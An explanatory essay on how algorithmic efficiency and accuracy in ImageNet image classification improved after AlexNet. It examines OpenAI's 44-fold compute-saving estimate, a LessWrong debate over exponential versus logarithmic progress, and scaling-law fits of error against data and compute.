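# Was algorithmic progress in image classification after AlexNet exponential or logarithmic? What measured compute savings show and hide

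## What is the dispute about?

Image classification is the task of assigning a picture to one category, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine", from a fixed list. Since 2012 the leading programs for this task have been neural networks, which learn it from labelled examples. They have improved partly because chips got faster and companies bought more of them, and partly because researchers found methods that get better results from the same amount of calculation. This second kind of improvement is called algorithmic progress.

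Algorithmic progress is hard to measure because most published results mix it with the effects of larger machines. In 2020 the AI company OpenAI published an estimate for image classification which implied that efficiency was growing exponentially. A critic on the forum LessWrong replied that accuracy on the test OpenAI used had improved only logarithmically, and that savings on solved problems are weak evidence of progress on new ones.

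### ImageNet and AlexNet

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that people have labelled by content. Jia Deng, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues introduced it in 2009. In arguments about progress, the name usually means the subset that a yearly competition used, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Entrants trained their programs on these images, and the organisers scored the programs on other images, because a program could get a perfect score on the training images by memorising them.

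Two scores are in common use. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images whose labelled class is the program's first guess. Top-5 accuracy is the share whose labelled class is among its first five guesses. Top-5 is arguably fairer, because a photograph labelled "tennis ball" may well have a dog in it too. A program guessing at random would score 0.1% on top-1 and 0.5% on top-5. The error rate is 100% minus the accuracy, so a top-5 accuracy of 80% is a top-5 error of 20%.

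The competition began in 2010, and in its first two years every team got at least a quarter of the images wrong. According to AI Impacts' 2020 case study, *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, only one entry in 2012 did better, mislabelling 16.4% (counting top-5 errors). This was AlexNet, built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. It was a convolutional neural network, which scans the whole picture with the same small pattern detectors.

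LeNet, an earlier convolutional network, had done well on small datasets. But according to the textbook chapter *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks (AlexNet)*, other techniques, such as support vector machines, often beat neural networks for much of the time between the early 1990s and 2012. After AlexNet, the field turned to deep learning, and AlexNet's accuracy became a natural baseline for measuring later networks.

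It is debatable how sharp a break 2012 was. AI Impacts found that the fall in errors that year amounted to no more than ten years of progress at the earlier pace, whether measured by the error rate, its logarithm or its inverse. The comparison is rough because the earlier pace is based on only two years of competition results.

### Training and what it costs

A neural network is in effect a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training from scratch begins with random weights. The training program feeds in a picture, the formula gives a score for each of the 1,000 classes, and the program shifts the weights slightly to raise the score of the correct class. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch, and training usually takes dozens of them. The result is a file of weights. Anyone with a copy can classify pictures without training anything, and one of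 the critic's arguments depends on this.

Training adjusts the network's weights, but people choose how large each adjustment should be, how quickly to reduce its size as training goes on, and how to lay out the network (its architecture). Researchers call such settings hyperparameters, though some don't count the architecture as one.

Each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total over a training run is its training compute. This is roughly the number of operations per picture, times the number of pictures, times the number of epochs. Training for 90 epochs on ImageNet means showing the network about 115 million pictures, counting repeats. A better method can save compute by needing fewer operations per picture or by reaching the same accuracy in fewer epochs.

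Compute is measured in operations, not in hours or dollars. *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25* (2018), from the deep learning teaching group fast.ai, describes an entry in DAWNBench, a Stanford competition in training models quickly and cheaply. Spreading the work over more chips shortens training, and cheaper chip rental lowers its cost. Neither necessarily reduces the number of operations, so neither counts as algorithmic progress in the sense used here.

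Algorithmic progress here means algorithmic efficiency, or how little training compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI reported that training a network to AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet took 44 times less compute than it had in 2012. They estimated that the compute needed had halved every 16 months. Moore's law, which they took as a doubling of computation per dollar every two years, would have cut the cost by a factor of 11 over the same period.

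### Exponential and logarithmic

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period of time. If efficiency doubles every 16 months, it goes from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8 over four years. The compute needed for a fixed result halves each time, for example from 64 units to 32 to 16 to 8.

Growth is logarithmic when each multiplication of the input by the same factor adds the same amount to the result. Suppose that a classifier reaches 60% accuracy with one unit of compute and that every tenfold increase in compute adds five percentage points. Suppose also that its makers can afford ten times more compute each year. With these invented numbers:

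| Year | Compute (units) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 10 | 65% |
| 3 | 100 | 70% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 75% |

The four accuracies here rise logarithmically with compute but linearly with time, because the exponential growth of the compute budget exactly offsets its diminishing returns.

The choice of what to measure matters just as much. Suppose a classifier's accuracy rises from 90% to 95% and then to 97.5% over equal intervals of time. The gains in accuracy shrink from five percentage points to two and a half, but the error rate halves each time, which is an exponential decline. "Exponential progress" and "logarithmic progress" are therefore meaningful only if one names both the quantity measured and the quantity it is plotted against. People often use the terms to mean just "fast" and "slow", so it is easy to overlook that one of these quantities is missing.

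### The exchange on LessWrong

Vermillion (2020) posted *The Colliding Exponentials of AI* on 14 October 2020 on LessWrong, a forum whose members have long been interested in AI and its risks. The post argued that three exponential trends were acting on AI at the same time: better algorithms, bigger budgets and faster hardware. As evidence of better algorithms, Vermillion cited OpenAI's 44-fold figure, along with compute savings in machine translation and in games such as Go, Dota 2 and chess. Vermillion then extended all three trends to 2030.

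A commenter on *The Colliding Exponentials of AI* thought that the post had misread the numbers or taken them out of context. He pointed out that the quickest way to get AlexNet's accuracy is to take AlexNet's weights, which is "infinitely (literally) faster" than training the network because it involves no training. Less extreme shortcuts include starting from the weights of AlexNet or another image classifier, or choosing hyperparameters after seeing how a trained AlexNet behaves. He thought that once somebody has solved a task, it becomes trivial to find models that learn it far faster, because "you're already working down from a solution".

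Vermillion asked whether this meant that researchers had got most of their savings by fine-tuning copied weights. The critic replied with a broader claim. He counted algorithms and architectures among the hyperparameters, and held that most of the improvement in computer vision came from tuning optimisation methods on the same datasets that AlexNet had been built around. Someone who knows one very good solution to ImageNet can tune a new method for it much more quickly, even without copying any weights. He allowed for exceptions, such as the move in language processing from LSTMs, networks that read a text one word after another, to attention, which lets a network relate all the words of a passage to each other directly. He said this was a shift in how people thought about the problem and could not be called tuning.

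The critic concluded that speedups on solved tasks do not generalise, "since the solution is only obvious in hindsight". He regarded ImageNet and similar datasets as a niche consisting of small square pictures of things that people can easily tell apart, and he saw little progress on almost any dataset for predicting time series. As a thought experiment, he suggested that engineers could have built a circuit in 2012 that ran only AlexNet and might have been 100 or 1,000 times faster. He was not a hardware engineer and meant these numbers only as an illustration. Nobody does this, he argued, because research aims to find techniques that work on more than one problem.

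He also doubted that published successes were a fair sample. He said the evidence for exponential efficiency was cherry-picked, since even the wider collections of benchmark results cover problems that hundreds of people are working on. He wrote that negative findings get little attention, and that few researchers go back to test the standard closing remark that a method "should generalize to other problems". His main example of a result that looked weaker on inspection was a deep neural network for forecasting earthquake aftershocks, published in *Nature*. Other researchers later found that a one-neuron model, in effect a simple regression, was more informative on the same data.

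The critic wrote that improvements in accuracy on ImageNet itself "are logarithmic rather than exponential", and that scores seemed to have reached a ceiling at about human level or a bit below. He did not say whether he was measuring accuracy against years, compute or research effort. Someone replying in the thread disputed the ceiling, arguing that the best models were by then more accurate than the labels used to grade them.

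However, he did not insist on the word "logarithmic". In the same comment he said that "if you want to look for exp improvement you can always find it", and that the same was true of logarithmic improvement. He objected that OpenAI had shown the public an exponential without mentioning this, which he called disingenuous. OpenAI did publish a list of limitations with the figure. The first was that the analysis used a small number of data points from a few tasks, and that it was unclear how far the trends would hold for other AI tasks.

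Another commenter in the thread also thought that Vermillion had overestimated algorithmic progress, but for a somewhat different reason. Some improvements let researchers do what they already know how to do more efficiently, and others let them explore new things more efficiently. The commenter argued that only the second kind matters for how soon AI with transformative or general abilities will arrive, guessed that the split so far was about half and half, and hoped that somebody would work out a real number. Vermillion conceded that the post's estimates covered essentially only the first kind, and edited the post to report having become "less confident and bullish about algorithmic progress". The critic admitted that he leaned towards exponential improvement "at the end of the day", but he made his living from an AI startup and suspected that his incentives were pushing him that way.

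The dispute mixes two questions. The first is how much compute newer methods save at a different accuracy level on ImageNet, such as one well above AlexNet's. The second is how much they save on a different problem, for which nobody has yet tuned them. The critic's argument about hindsight concerns other problems, and if he is right, the 44-fold figure is too high for them. For higher accuracy levels on ImageNet, the figure may well be too low. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a later analysis of the same question, an easily reached accuracy makes better algorithms look less important than they are, because early models can reach it simply by using more compute.

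## How was the 44-fold saving measured?

Computer scientists usually compare methods for a classical problem, such as sorting a list, by counting the operations each one needs to get the same result. Machine learning researchers more often report a higher score without the compute used to reach it. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) applied the older approach to image classification by fixing the score and counting the training operations each network needed to reach it.

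The score was 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, which a modern copy of AlexNet reaches by the end of its training. Hernandez and Brown took this copy and most of the later networks from the example programs of PyTorch, a free software library for neural networks. They trained the networks from scratch and counted the epochs each one needed to reach that score. They mostly kept PyTorch's suggested settings and did little tuning. They tried other learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) on one network, ResNet-18, and the suggested settings did best.

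### From two networks to a ratio

The formula for each network's training compute is epochs × 1.28 million images × operations per image. AlexNet needs 0.77 billion operations per image and trained for 90 epochs, which makes about 88.7 quadrillion operations. The cheapest network in the comparison was EfficientNet-b0, which Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, introduced at Google. It needs 0.39 billion operations per image and matched AlexNet after 4 epochs, or about 2.0 quadrillion operations. The number of images is the same for both and cancels out, so the ratio depends on only four numbers:

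(90 × 0.77) ÷ (4 × 0.39) = 69.3 ÷ 1.56 ≈ 44

Hernandez and Brown's appendix has a mislabelled column, which lists 266.1 for AlexNet and 6.0 for EfficientNet-b0 under the heading "teraflop/s-days". One teraflop/s-day is a trillion operations per second for a day, or 86.4 quadrillion operations. By that unit, AlexNet would have needed about 260 times as much compute as the formula gives. The entries fit the formula if the unit is a quadrillion operations and each total includes a further factor of 3.

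Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) explain such a factor in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. Running a picture forwards through the network is a third of the work of training. The program then goes backwards through the layers to find out how to change the weights, which takes about twice as many operations.

In the correct units, AlexNet took 3.1 teraflop/s-days and EfficientNet-b0 took 0.069, according to *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), a public list of efficiency records that OpenAI set up to go with the paper. OpenAI's earlier survey of training runs, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, gives 5.4 for AlexNet, mainly because it counts a multiplication and its accompanying addition as two operations, while the 2020 paper counts them as one. This choice doesn't affect the 44-fold saving, because it changes every network's total by the same factor.

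### The record holders

Hernandez and Brown compared AlexNet with 15 later networks, and not all of them were cheaper. VGG-11 ended up far more accurate than AlexNet (86.8% in their run), but it needed 1.4 times as much compute to reach AlexNet's level. ResNet-50, one of the most widely used networks of the period, saved only a factor of 2.2. The 44-fold figure follows the networks that were the cheapest so far when they came out:

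| Network | Published | Epochs | Billion operations per image | Gain from fewer epochs | Gain from cheaper epochs | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
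| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

The total gain is the product of the two columns before it, apart from rounding. GoogLeNet's 0.38 means that it used 2.6 times as much compute per picture as AlexNet, but it needed so few passes through the training pictures that it used less compute overall. The ShuffleNets needed more passes than GoogLeNet, but each pass took very little compute. Neither column rises steadily, and the total does so only because a network has to beat the previous record to be included in the table.

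Tan and Le count MobileNet and ShuffleNet among the networks that researchers designed by hand to be small enough for mobile phones. The designers wanted these networks to use little compute when running, and the saving in training them to AlexNet's level was probably a by-product. The series also starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out any compute that AlexNet saved over earlier methods.

### Where the savings came from

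Hernandez and Brown attribute the saving to sparsity, batch normalisation, residual connections, better sizing and architecture search. They ran only a few experiments to test this and otherwise relied on less direct evidence, including what each network's designers had credited. They note that designers have an incentive to stress what is new. A more thorough study would have removed one feature at a time from the successful networks.

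Sparsity means leaving out many of the possible connections between a network's units. GoogLeNet's designers named it as their main inspiration, and GoogLeNet was 4.3 times as efficient as AlexNet. ShuffleNet replaced one dense type of layer with a sparser one, and ShuffleNet v2 was 25 times as efficient as AlexNet. If sparsity accounted for the same factor of 4.3 there, the remaining factor of 5.8 would come from batch normalisation and residual connections, which are shortcuts that let a signal skip layers.

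Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network so that their average and spread stay steady during training. Hernandez and Brown credit it with a 14-fold saving on an earlier network, Inception, but that saving also reflects other changes. Ioffe and Szegedy, who introduced the technique in *Batch Normalization* (2015), trained Inception to 72.2% top-1 accuracy in 31.0 million steps. Adding batch normalisation and changing nothing else cut this to 13.3 million, a factor of 2.3. They reached 2.1 million steps by also raising the learning rate fivefold, removing a technique called dropout and changing several other settings. Batch normalisation did make the higher learning rate possible, since the original Inception broke down at that rate. It is therefore hard to say how much of the 14-fold saving came from batch normalisation, and harder still to say how much of the 44-fold saving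 did.

A network large enough to reach 93% accuracy uses more operations than necessary to reach 79%, AlexNet's level. When Hernandez and Brown made ResNet-50 somewhat shallower and narrower and fed it smaller images, it became 2.1 times as efficient at reaching that level. EfficientNet-b0 came from an architecture search, in which a program tries many layouts and keeps the best. It was 1.8 times as efficient as ShuffleNet v2, though that figure excludes the operations used by the search itself.

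These factors do not simply multiply. Hernandez and Brown think gains may combine in ways that are hard to predict. When they tried to train a ShuffleNet without batch normalisation, it learned nothing.

### Six points and a curve

The doubling time of 16 months holds up fairly well as an average. June 2012 to May 2019 is almost exactly seven years, or 84 months, and 44 is about 5.46 doublings, so the two end points alone give 15.4 months. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of all six gains, using the dates in OpenAI's list, gives 15.8 months, or about 17 without AlexNet. The dates support the seven years in Hernandez and Brown's abstract rather than the six years in one of their tables, which would mean a doubling every 13 months.

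The six data points also rule out linear and logarithmic growth in the efficiency of reaching AlexNet's accuracy. If efficiency had grown by the same amount every year, it would have been about 15 times AlexNet's when GoogLeNet appeared and about 31 times when MobileNet did. The measured values were 4.3 and 11. A logarithmic curve, which rises quickly and then flattens, would fit even worse. Accuracy itself may have followed a different curve.

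It is much less clear that the doubling time was constant. Measured from one record to the next, it was 13 months, 23 months, under 3 months, almost 4 years and 13 months again. There is no record between September 2014 and April 2017. Progress that gradually sped up or slowed down could have produced much the same six points.

Erdil and Besiroglu had more data, since they built on a dataset of 124 vision models. They too assumed a constant pace, because their data were too thin to estimate a separate pace for each year, and they warned readers not to conclude that the pace had been constant. OpenAI believed it had missed some records and asked researchers to send them in. But it last changed the list on 1 June 2020, less than two months after creating it, and the list still has only the original six entries at AlexNet's level.

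### Choices that move the number

AlexNet's 90 epochs are the least reliable of the four numbers behind the ratio. The target is AlexNet's own final accuracy, and accuracy rises very slowly towards the end of training, so training AlexNet for longer makes all later networks look more efficient. After 62 epochs, the copy of AlexNet had reached 78.8%, 0.3 percentage points short of the target. Hernandez and Brown point out that if the original AlexNet had trained for only 62 epochs, they would have calculated a 30-fold gain, or a doubling every 17 months over seven years. They saw no way to correct for this without making the measure much more complicated, and listed it as a limitation.

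The 44-fold ratio is sensitive to small changes in EfficientNet-b0's epoch count because that count is only 4. With one more epoch the ratio would be 36, and with one fewer it would be 59. Mingxing Tan, one of EfficientNet's designers, provided the count and also did an extra run with a shorter warm-up, the opening phase of training in which the learning rate climbs to its full value. The warm-up had lasted five epochs, so under the old settings the network would still have been warming up at the point where it matched AlexNet with the shorter warm-up.

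EfficientNet was also trained differently, with another optimiser and more elaborate distortions of the training pictures. Tan and Le attribute their gains partly to training settings "customized for EfficientNet". The increase from 25-fold to 44-fold therefore reflects changes in both the training recipe and the network.

The learning-rate schedule made an even bigger difference. The original schedule kept the rate constant for 30 epochs and then cut it to a tenth. Many networks matched AlexNet at exactly 31 epochs, right after the cut. Hernandez and Brown then replaced the steps with a smooth decline, which often raised the measured efficiency 2 to 4 times, with no meaningful difference in final accuracy. If GoogLeNet was one of those networks, this change alone raised its gain from 1.1 to 4.3.

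There is a good argument for the smoother schedule. Designers generally tune a network for its accuracy at the end of training, so without some adjustment the later networks would be tested at an accuracy they weren't tuned for, while AlexNet would be tested at its own. Hernandez and Brown think that further tuning could only have increased the gains. But they left AlexNet on the stepped schedule of the original paper, and they do not report how it does on a smooth one. If a smooth schedule would also have let AlexNet reach the same accuracy sooner, some of the 44-fold saving is due to a better schedule that would have worked in 2012 as well. That can still be called algorithmic progress, but not progress in network design.

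The target is lower than the original AlexNet's score. Hernandez and Brown list 83.0% for the original, about four points above PyTorch's copy. According to PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.alexnet*, the copy scores 79.066% after a "simplified training recipe". PyTorch's documentation page *AlexNet* describes the copy's architecture as slightly different from the original.

Part of the gap may come from how accuracy was measured. Hernandez and Brown tested each network on a single central crop of each picture, whereas some research teams average a network's answers over many crops. In *Batch Normalization*, averaging alone lowers one network's top-5 error from 7.8% to 5.8%. To the extent that the gap is real, it makes the newer networks look more efficient than they were, because they would have needed more epochs to reach 83%, while AlexNet's count would have stayed at 90.

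Other features of the copy may make the measured saving too small. Hernandez and Brown understood that it starts from better-chosen random weights than the original did, which would make the old method look better than it was. Erdil and Besiroglu distrust re-implementations in general and left them out of their own dataset, arguing that an old network running on modern software benefits from later progress. That objection seems weaker here, because most of the software they mention makes chips carry out the same operations faster, which doesn't change the number of operations counted.

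Of these choices, only the shorter AlexNet run has a measured effect on the final ratio, which it lowers by about a third. The general size of the saving seems reliable, but the second digit of "44" is not very meaningful.

### The same measurement elsewhere

Hernandez and Brown worried that the pace of progress might depend on the accuracy level, so they did a rougher calculation for ResNet-50's level, 92.9% top-5. They report a 10-fold saving over four years and a doubling time of 17 months, and were surprised that it was so close to the 16 months at AlexNet's level.

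These numbers are not quite consistent. A 10-fold saving in four years is a doubling every 14 months. The inputs also suggest a smaller saving. ResNet-50 needs 3.86 billion operations per image and was trained for 90 epochs. EfficientNet-b1, the newer network, took 71 epochs, and Tan and Le put it at 0.70 billion operations per image. The saving is then (90 × 3.86) ÷ (71 × 0.70), or about 7-fold. OpenAI's list gives totals of 17 and 0.75 teraflop/s-days, a ratio of about 23, but the 0.75 seems to omit the factor of 3 for the backward pass. Including it brings the ratio to between 7 and 8.

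A 7-fold saving over four years does give a doubling time of 17 months. However, Hernandez and Brown elsewhere count three and a half years from ResNet-50 to EfficientNet, which would give 15 months. The check suggests that the pace at AlexNet's level was not a fluke, but it compares only two networks, and the near match between 16 and 17 months is partly luck.

They found faster progress on other tasks:

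| Older system | Newer system | Task | Saving | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | Transformer | English–French translation | 61-fold | 3 years | 6 months |
| GNMT | Transformer | English–French translation, higher score | 9-fold | 1 year | 4 months |
| AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | Go | 8-fold | 1 year | 4 months |
| OpenAI Five | OpenAI Five Rerun | Dota 2 (a team video game) | 5-fold | 2 months | 25 days |

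Each row compares only two systems. For the 61-fold saving, Hernandez and Brown put Seq2Seq at 40 quintillion operations. The Transformer, the attention-based design behind today's language models, took 3.3 quintillion for its full training and matched Seq2Seq's score about 20% of the way through. But the Seq2Seq entry in OpenAI's list is an ensemble, meaning several networks that work together on each translation. OpenAI's earlier survey had estimated 7 to 8 quintillion operations for Seq2Seq, apparently for a single network, so about a factor of five in the 61 comes from the ensemble. The comparison is still fair at that score, since the ensemble achieved it, but ensembles use a lot of extra compute for a small gain in accuracy.

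The eightfold saving for Go is the product of two estimates. AlphaZero's full training took 4.4 times fewer operations than AlphaGo Zero's, and AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps. Hernandez and Brown caution that the Go and Dota results cover short periods and come mostly from single research groups, so their rates of progress are not directly comparable with those for vision and translation.

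The Dota figure has the least to do with better algorithms. OpenAI Five beat the world champions in April 2019. According to OpenAI's *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), its training used 770 petaflop/s-days over ten months. During that time the game's publisher kept releasing new versions, and the researchers changed the network and its training more than twenty times, carrying over the old weights each time. They then trained Rerun from scratch, using only the final version of the game and the final design. It needed 150 petaflop/s-days and won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. The researchers write that they could not have trained Rerun without the lessons of the first run. Much of the fivefold saving therefore came from already knowing what to build and from training on a single version of the game.

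### Why Moore's law is not part of the 44

The 44-fold saving is a reduction in the number of operations, and AlexNet needs as many operations on a new chip as on an old one. The saving therefore doesn't include the 11-fold gain from Moore's law, and it would be a mistake to divide 44 by 11 and credit better algorithms with only a 4-fold gain.

The 44-fold saving in operations multiplies with any gain in computation per dollar. If computation per dollar doubles every two years, it grows by a factor of 2^3.5, or about 11, in seven years. Reaching AlexNet's accuracy in 2019 would take 44 times fewer operations than in 2012, each at about an eleventh of the price, so the total cost would fall by a factor of nearly 500.

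The 11-fold figure for hardware is calculated from the long-run pace of Moore's law, not measured. OpenAI acknowledged that "Moore's law" could also mean the actual trend in prices, which had recently slowed. On either definition, algorithms improved more than hardware at AlexNet's level of accuracy, even using the 30-fold figure.

The dollar cost of training can fall much faster than either factor implies. Hernandez and Brown report that entrants in Stanford's DAWNBench competition cut the cost of training to ResNet-50's accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year, a factor of 184. Some of that drop came from better algorithms, and the rest came from newer chips, cheaper rental and programs that used each chip more fully.

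## Did accuracy on ImageNet improve logarithmically?

The critic claims that ImageNet accuracy improved only logarithmically. The records support this fairly well for calendar time, but another curve fits at least as well as a logarithmic one for training data and compute. Much of the recent flattening comes from faulty labels.

### Accuracy over time

The yearly competition gives the cleanest series, because its organisers scored every team on the same hidden images. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, lists the winners' top-5 error for five of its eight years:

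| Year | Winner | Top-5 accuracy | Top-5 error | Right answers per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | A system without deep learning | 71.8% | 28.2% | 2.5 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 83.6% | 16.4% | 5.1 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 93.3% | 6.7% | 14 |
| 2015 | ResNet | 96.4% | 3.57% | 27 |
| 2017 | SENet | 97.75% | 2.25% | 43 |

Accuracy rose by almost six percentage points a year at the start and by less than one at the end. But the error rate fell by 24% a year from 2010 to 2012, by 36% a year from 2012 to 2014 and by 47% from 2014 to 2015. On a logarithmic scale, progress therefore sped up until 2015, then slowed as the annual fall in the error rate dropped to 21%. Between AlexNet and ResNet, the error rate halved about every 16 months, which happens to match OpenAI's doubling time for efficiency.

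A third option is the log-odds, the logarithm of the last column. On this scale, a step from 98% to 99% accuracy is as large as one from 1% to 2%. Progress was again fastest from 2014 to 2015 and slowest after that.

The classification contest ended in 2017, but researchers kept reporting top-1 accuracy on ImageNet's public validation images. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, list most of the scores below, and Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, give the last two. All of these networks were among the most accurate of their time:

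| Year | Network | Top-1 accuracy | Top-1 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | 56.4% | 43.6% |
| 2014 | VGG-16 | 71.6% | 28.4% |
| 2015 | ResNet-152 | 78.2% | 21.8% |
| 2017 | NASNet-A Large | 82.6% | 17.4% |
| 2018 | ResNeXt-101, pre-trained on Instagram photos | 85.4% | 14.6% |
| 2019 | Noisy Student | 88.4% | 11.6% |
| 2020 | Meta Pseudo Labels | 90.2% | 9.8% |
| 2021 | ViT-G/14 | 90.45% | 9.55% |

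After AlexNet, top-1 error took three years to halve and then more than four years to halve again. From 2015 to 2020, accuracy rose by about 2.4 points a year, nearly in a straight line.

One way to compare the possible shapes is to plot each series on different scales and see how close it comes to a straight line. The percentages below are the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, with the first year of each series counted as year 1:

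| Plot | Shape it tests | Top-5, 2010–2017 | Top-1, 2012–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against years | Linear | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy against the logarithm of years | Logarithmic | 98% | over 99% |
| Logarithm of the error against years | Exponential fall in error | 98% | 98% |
| Log-odds against years | S-shaped curve | 98% | 97% |

A logarithmic curve describes top-1 accuracy well over the decade after AlexNet. It fits only slightly better than an exponential, and that advantage depends on which year counts as the first. The five competition results can't distinguish between the three curved shapes. The critic was right that people who look for exponential or logarithmic improvement will find it.

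None of these fits can be extended reliably. The logarithmic curve through the competition results passes 100% accuracy in 2018. For 2026, the logarithmic curve through the top-1 scores gives 97%, and the exponential fall in error implies 96% accuracy. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, and the best got 91.3% on the 96% of validation images that show an object from one of the 1,000 classes. Accuracy therefore seems to have risen even more slowly than logarithmically since 2021.

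These records also reflect much more compute and data, not just better algorithms. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) reports that AlexNet trained on two graphics chips for five or six days, and Noisy Student on about 1,000 of Google's TPU chips for six days. Noisy Student also learned from a collection of 300 million extra photographs, and ViT-G/14 from about three billion.

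Ensembles and averaging over several crops also reduce error. The ResNet entry that won in 2015 was an ensemble with an error of 3.57%, while a single 101-layer ResNet tested on one crop of each picture has an error of 7.1%.

### Accuracy against training data

The best-known claim of logarithmic improvement in computer vision is about the amount of training data. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) used JFT-300M, Google's collection of 300 million web photographs. Software had assigned the labels, and about a fifth of them were wrong. The researchers trained a ResNet on the whole collection and others on random samples of 10, 30 and 100 million photographs, then adapted each network to object detection, which means finding and boxing the objects in a picture. Detection scores rose roughly logarithmically, so each tripling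 of the photographs added about the same amount. Scores for segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a class, rose the same way.

On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues compared just two networks. One was trained from scratch and reached 77.5% top-1 accuracy, and the other was first trained on all 300 million photographs and reached 79.2%. These two results can't show whether accuracy improved logarithmically with more data. The researchers thought they had underestimated the value of data, because they had based their training settings on experience with much smaller datasets and four epochs had already taken two months on 50 GPUs.

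In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues trained ResNets of many sizes on between 1 and 800 ImageNet pictures per class and kept the best size for each amount of data. With fewer than about 25 pictures per class, the networks did little better than guessing. Above that, the error followed a power law, so each doubling of the data multiplied the error by the same factor.

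The exponent was −0.309 for top-1 error and −0.488 for top-5 error, so doubling the data cut top-1 error by 19% and top-5 error by 29%. Both figures come from the same networks trained on the same images, so the measured rate of improvement depended on how many guesses the networks were allowed.

Hestness and colleagues found it curious that Sun's team had concluded the curve was logarithmic. But the Hestness team's own power law for images covers only about a 30-fold range of data, and over such a range a power law and a logarithm can look much alike. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, calls power laws only a good candidate for deep networks, because the studies that report them rarely test them statistically against other curves.

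They also compared different network designs on language and speech. A better design lowered the whole curve of error against training data without making it steeper. Under a pure power law, the better design therefore cuts the data needed by the same fraction at every error level.

### Accuracy against compute

Thompson and colleagues tested a logarithm and a power law directly on 51 ImageNet models from the research literature. Their measure of compute was the number of operations in a single pass through the network, not training compute. In the logarithmic fit, each tenfold increase in compute took 6 percentage points off the error, and this explained 36% of the variation between models. In the power-law fit, each tenfold increase cut the error by 22%, which explained 43%. (Adding the publication year, as a crude stand-in for better algorithms, raised that to 55%.)

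The power law fit slightly better, but neither curve explains half of the differences. If the error falls by 22% with each tenfold increase in compute, halving it takes roughly 500 times more compute, with a 95% confidence interval from about 130 to 15,000 times. For 13 models, the team could also estimate training compute from the number of chips, their speed and the running time. In that small sample, halving the error took more than 10,000 times more compute.

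The two curves are hard to tell apart because a power law with a small exponent starts out almost like a logarithm. The table uses the exponent from the 51 models, −0.11, and a logarithmic curve with the same initial slope:

| Compute | Error left under the power law | Error left under the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 78% | 75% |
| 100 | 60% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 47% | 24% |
| 10,000 | 36% | below zero |

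In this example the logarithm looks better because both curves begin with the same slope. When researchers fit both to data that end at a fairly high error and then extend them, the logarithm usually predicts less progress. With the power law, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by the same proportion, so the gains in points shrink, while with the logarithm each tenfold increase cuts it by another 6 points. Thompson and colleagues estimated that lowering top-1 error from 11.5% to 5% would take 100,000 times more compute under their power law and 10 trillion times more under their logarithm.

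Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay mainly about language models, relates this to a distinction in computer science. If returns are logarithmic, equal gains in accuracy need exponentially growing compute, which usually means a method can't solve the problem in practice. Under a power law, compute grows only polynomially, but a small exponent can make that nearly as bad. In the essay's main example, halving a language model's error takes about a million times more compute, far more than the 500-fold increase for images.

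Both fits mix models that differ in design, training method and data. Zhai and colleagues at Google isolated the effect of scale better by testing only one family, vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. They trained networks with five million to two billion weights on one million to three billion pictures. Compute ranged from under one core-day to over 10,000 core-days on Google's chips. The researchers then adapted the networks to ImageNet and measured the error.

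For over two orders of magnitude of compute, the best results followed a power law. At both ends they flattened, and the team described the whole curve with the formula

E = a(C + d)^(−b) + c

where E is the error, C is compute and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The constant d covers the low end, where even a network with almost no training gets a few pictures right. The constant c is a floor, the error that would remain with unlimited compute. Only the part of the error above the floor shrinks as a power law.

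This curve fits the evidence better than a logarithm, which has no floor and eventually gives a negative error. It also explains why accuracy has recently risen more slowly than the logarithmic fit over time. Near the floor, little avoidable error remains, so even cutting it by a large fraction barely changes accuracy. Zhai and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for other kinds of network or beyond the scales they tested.

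### Is the ceiling in the models or in the test?

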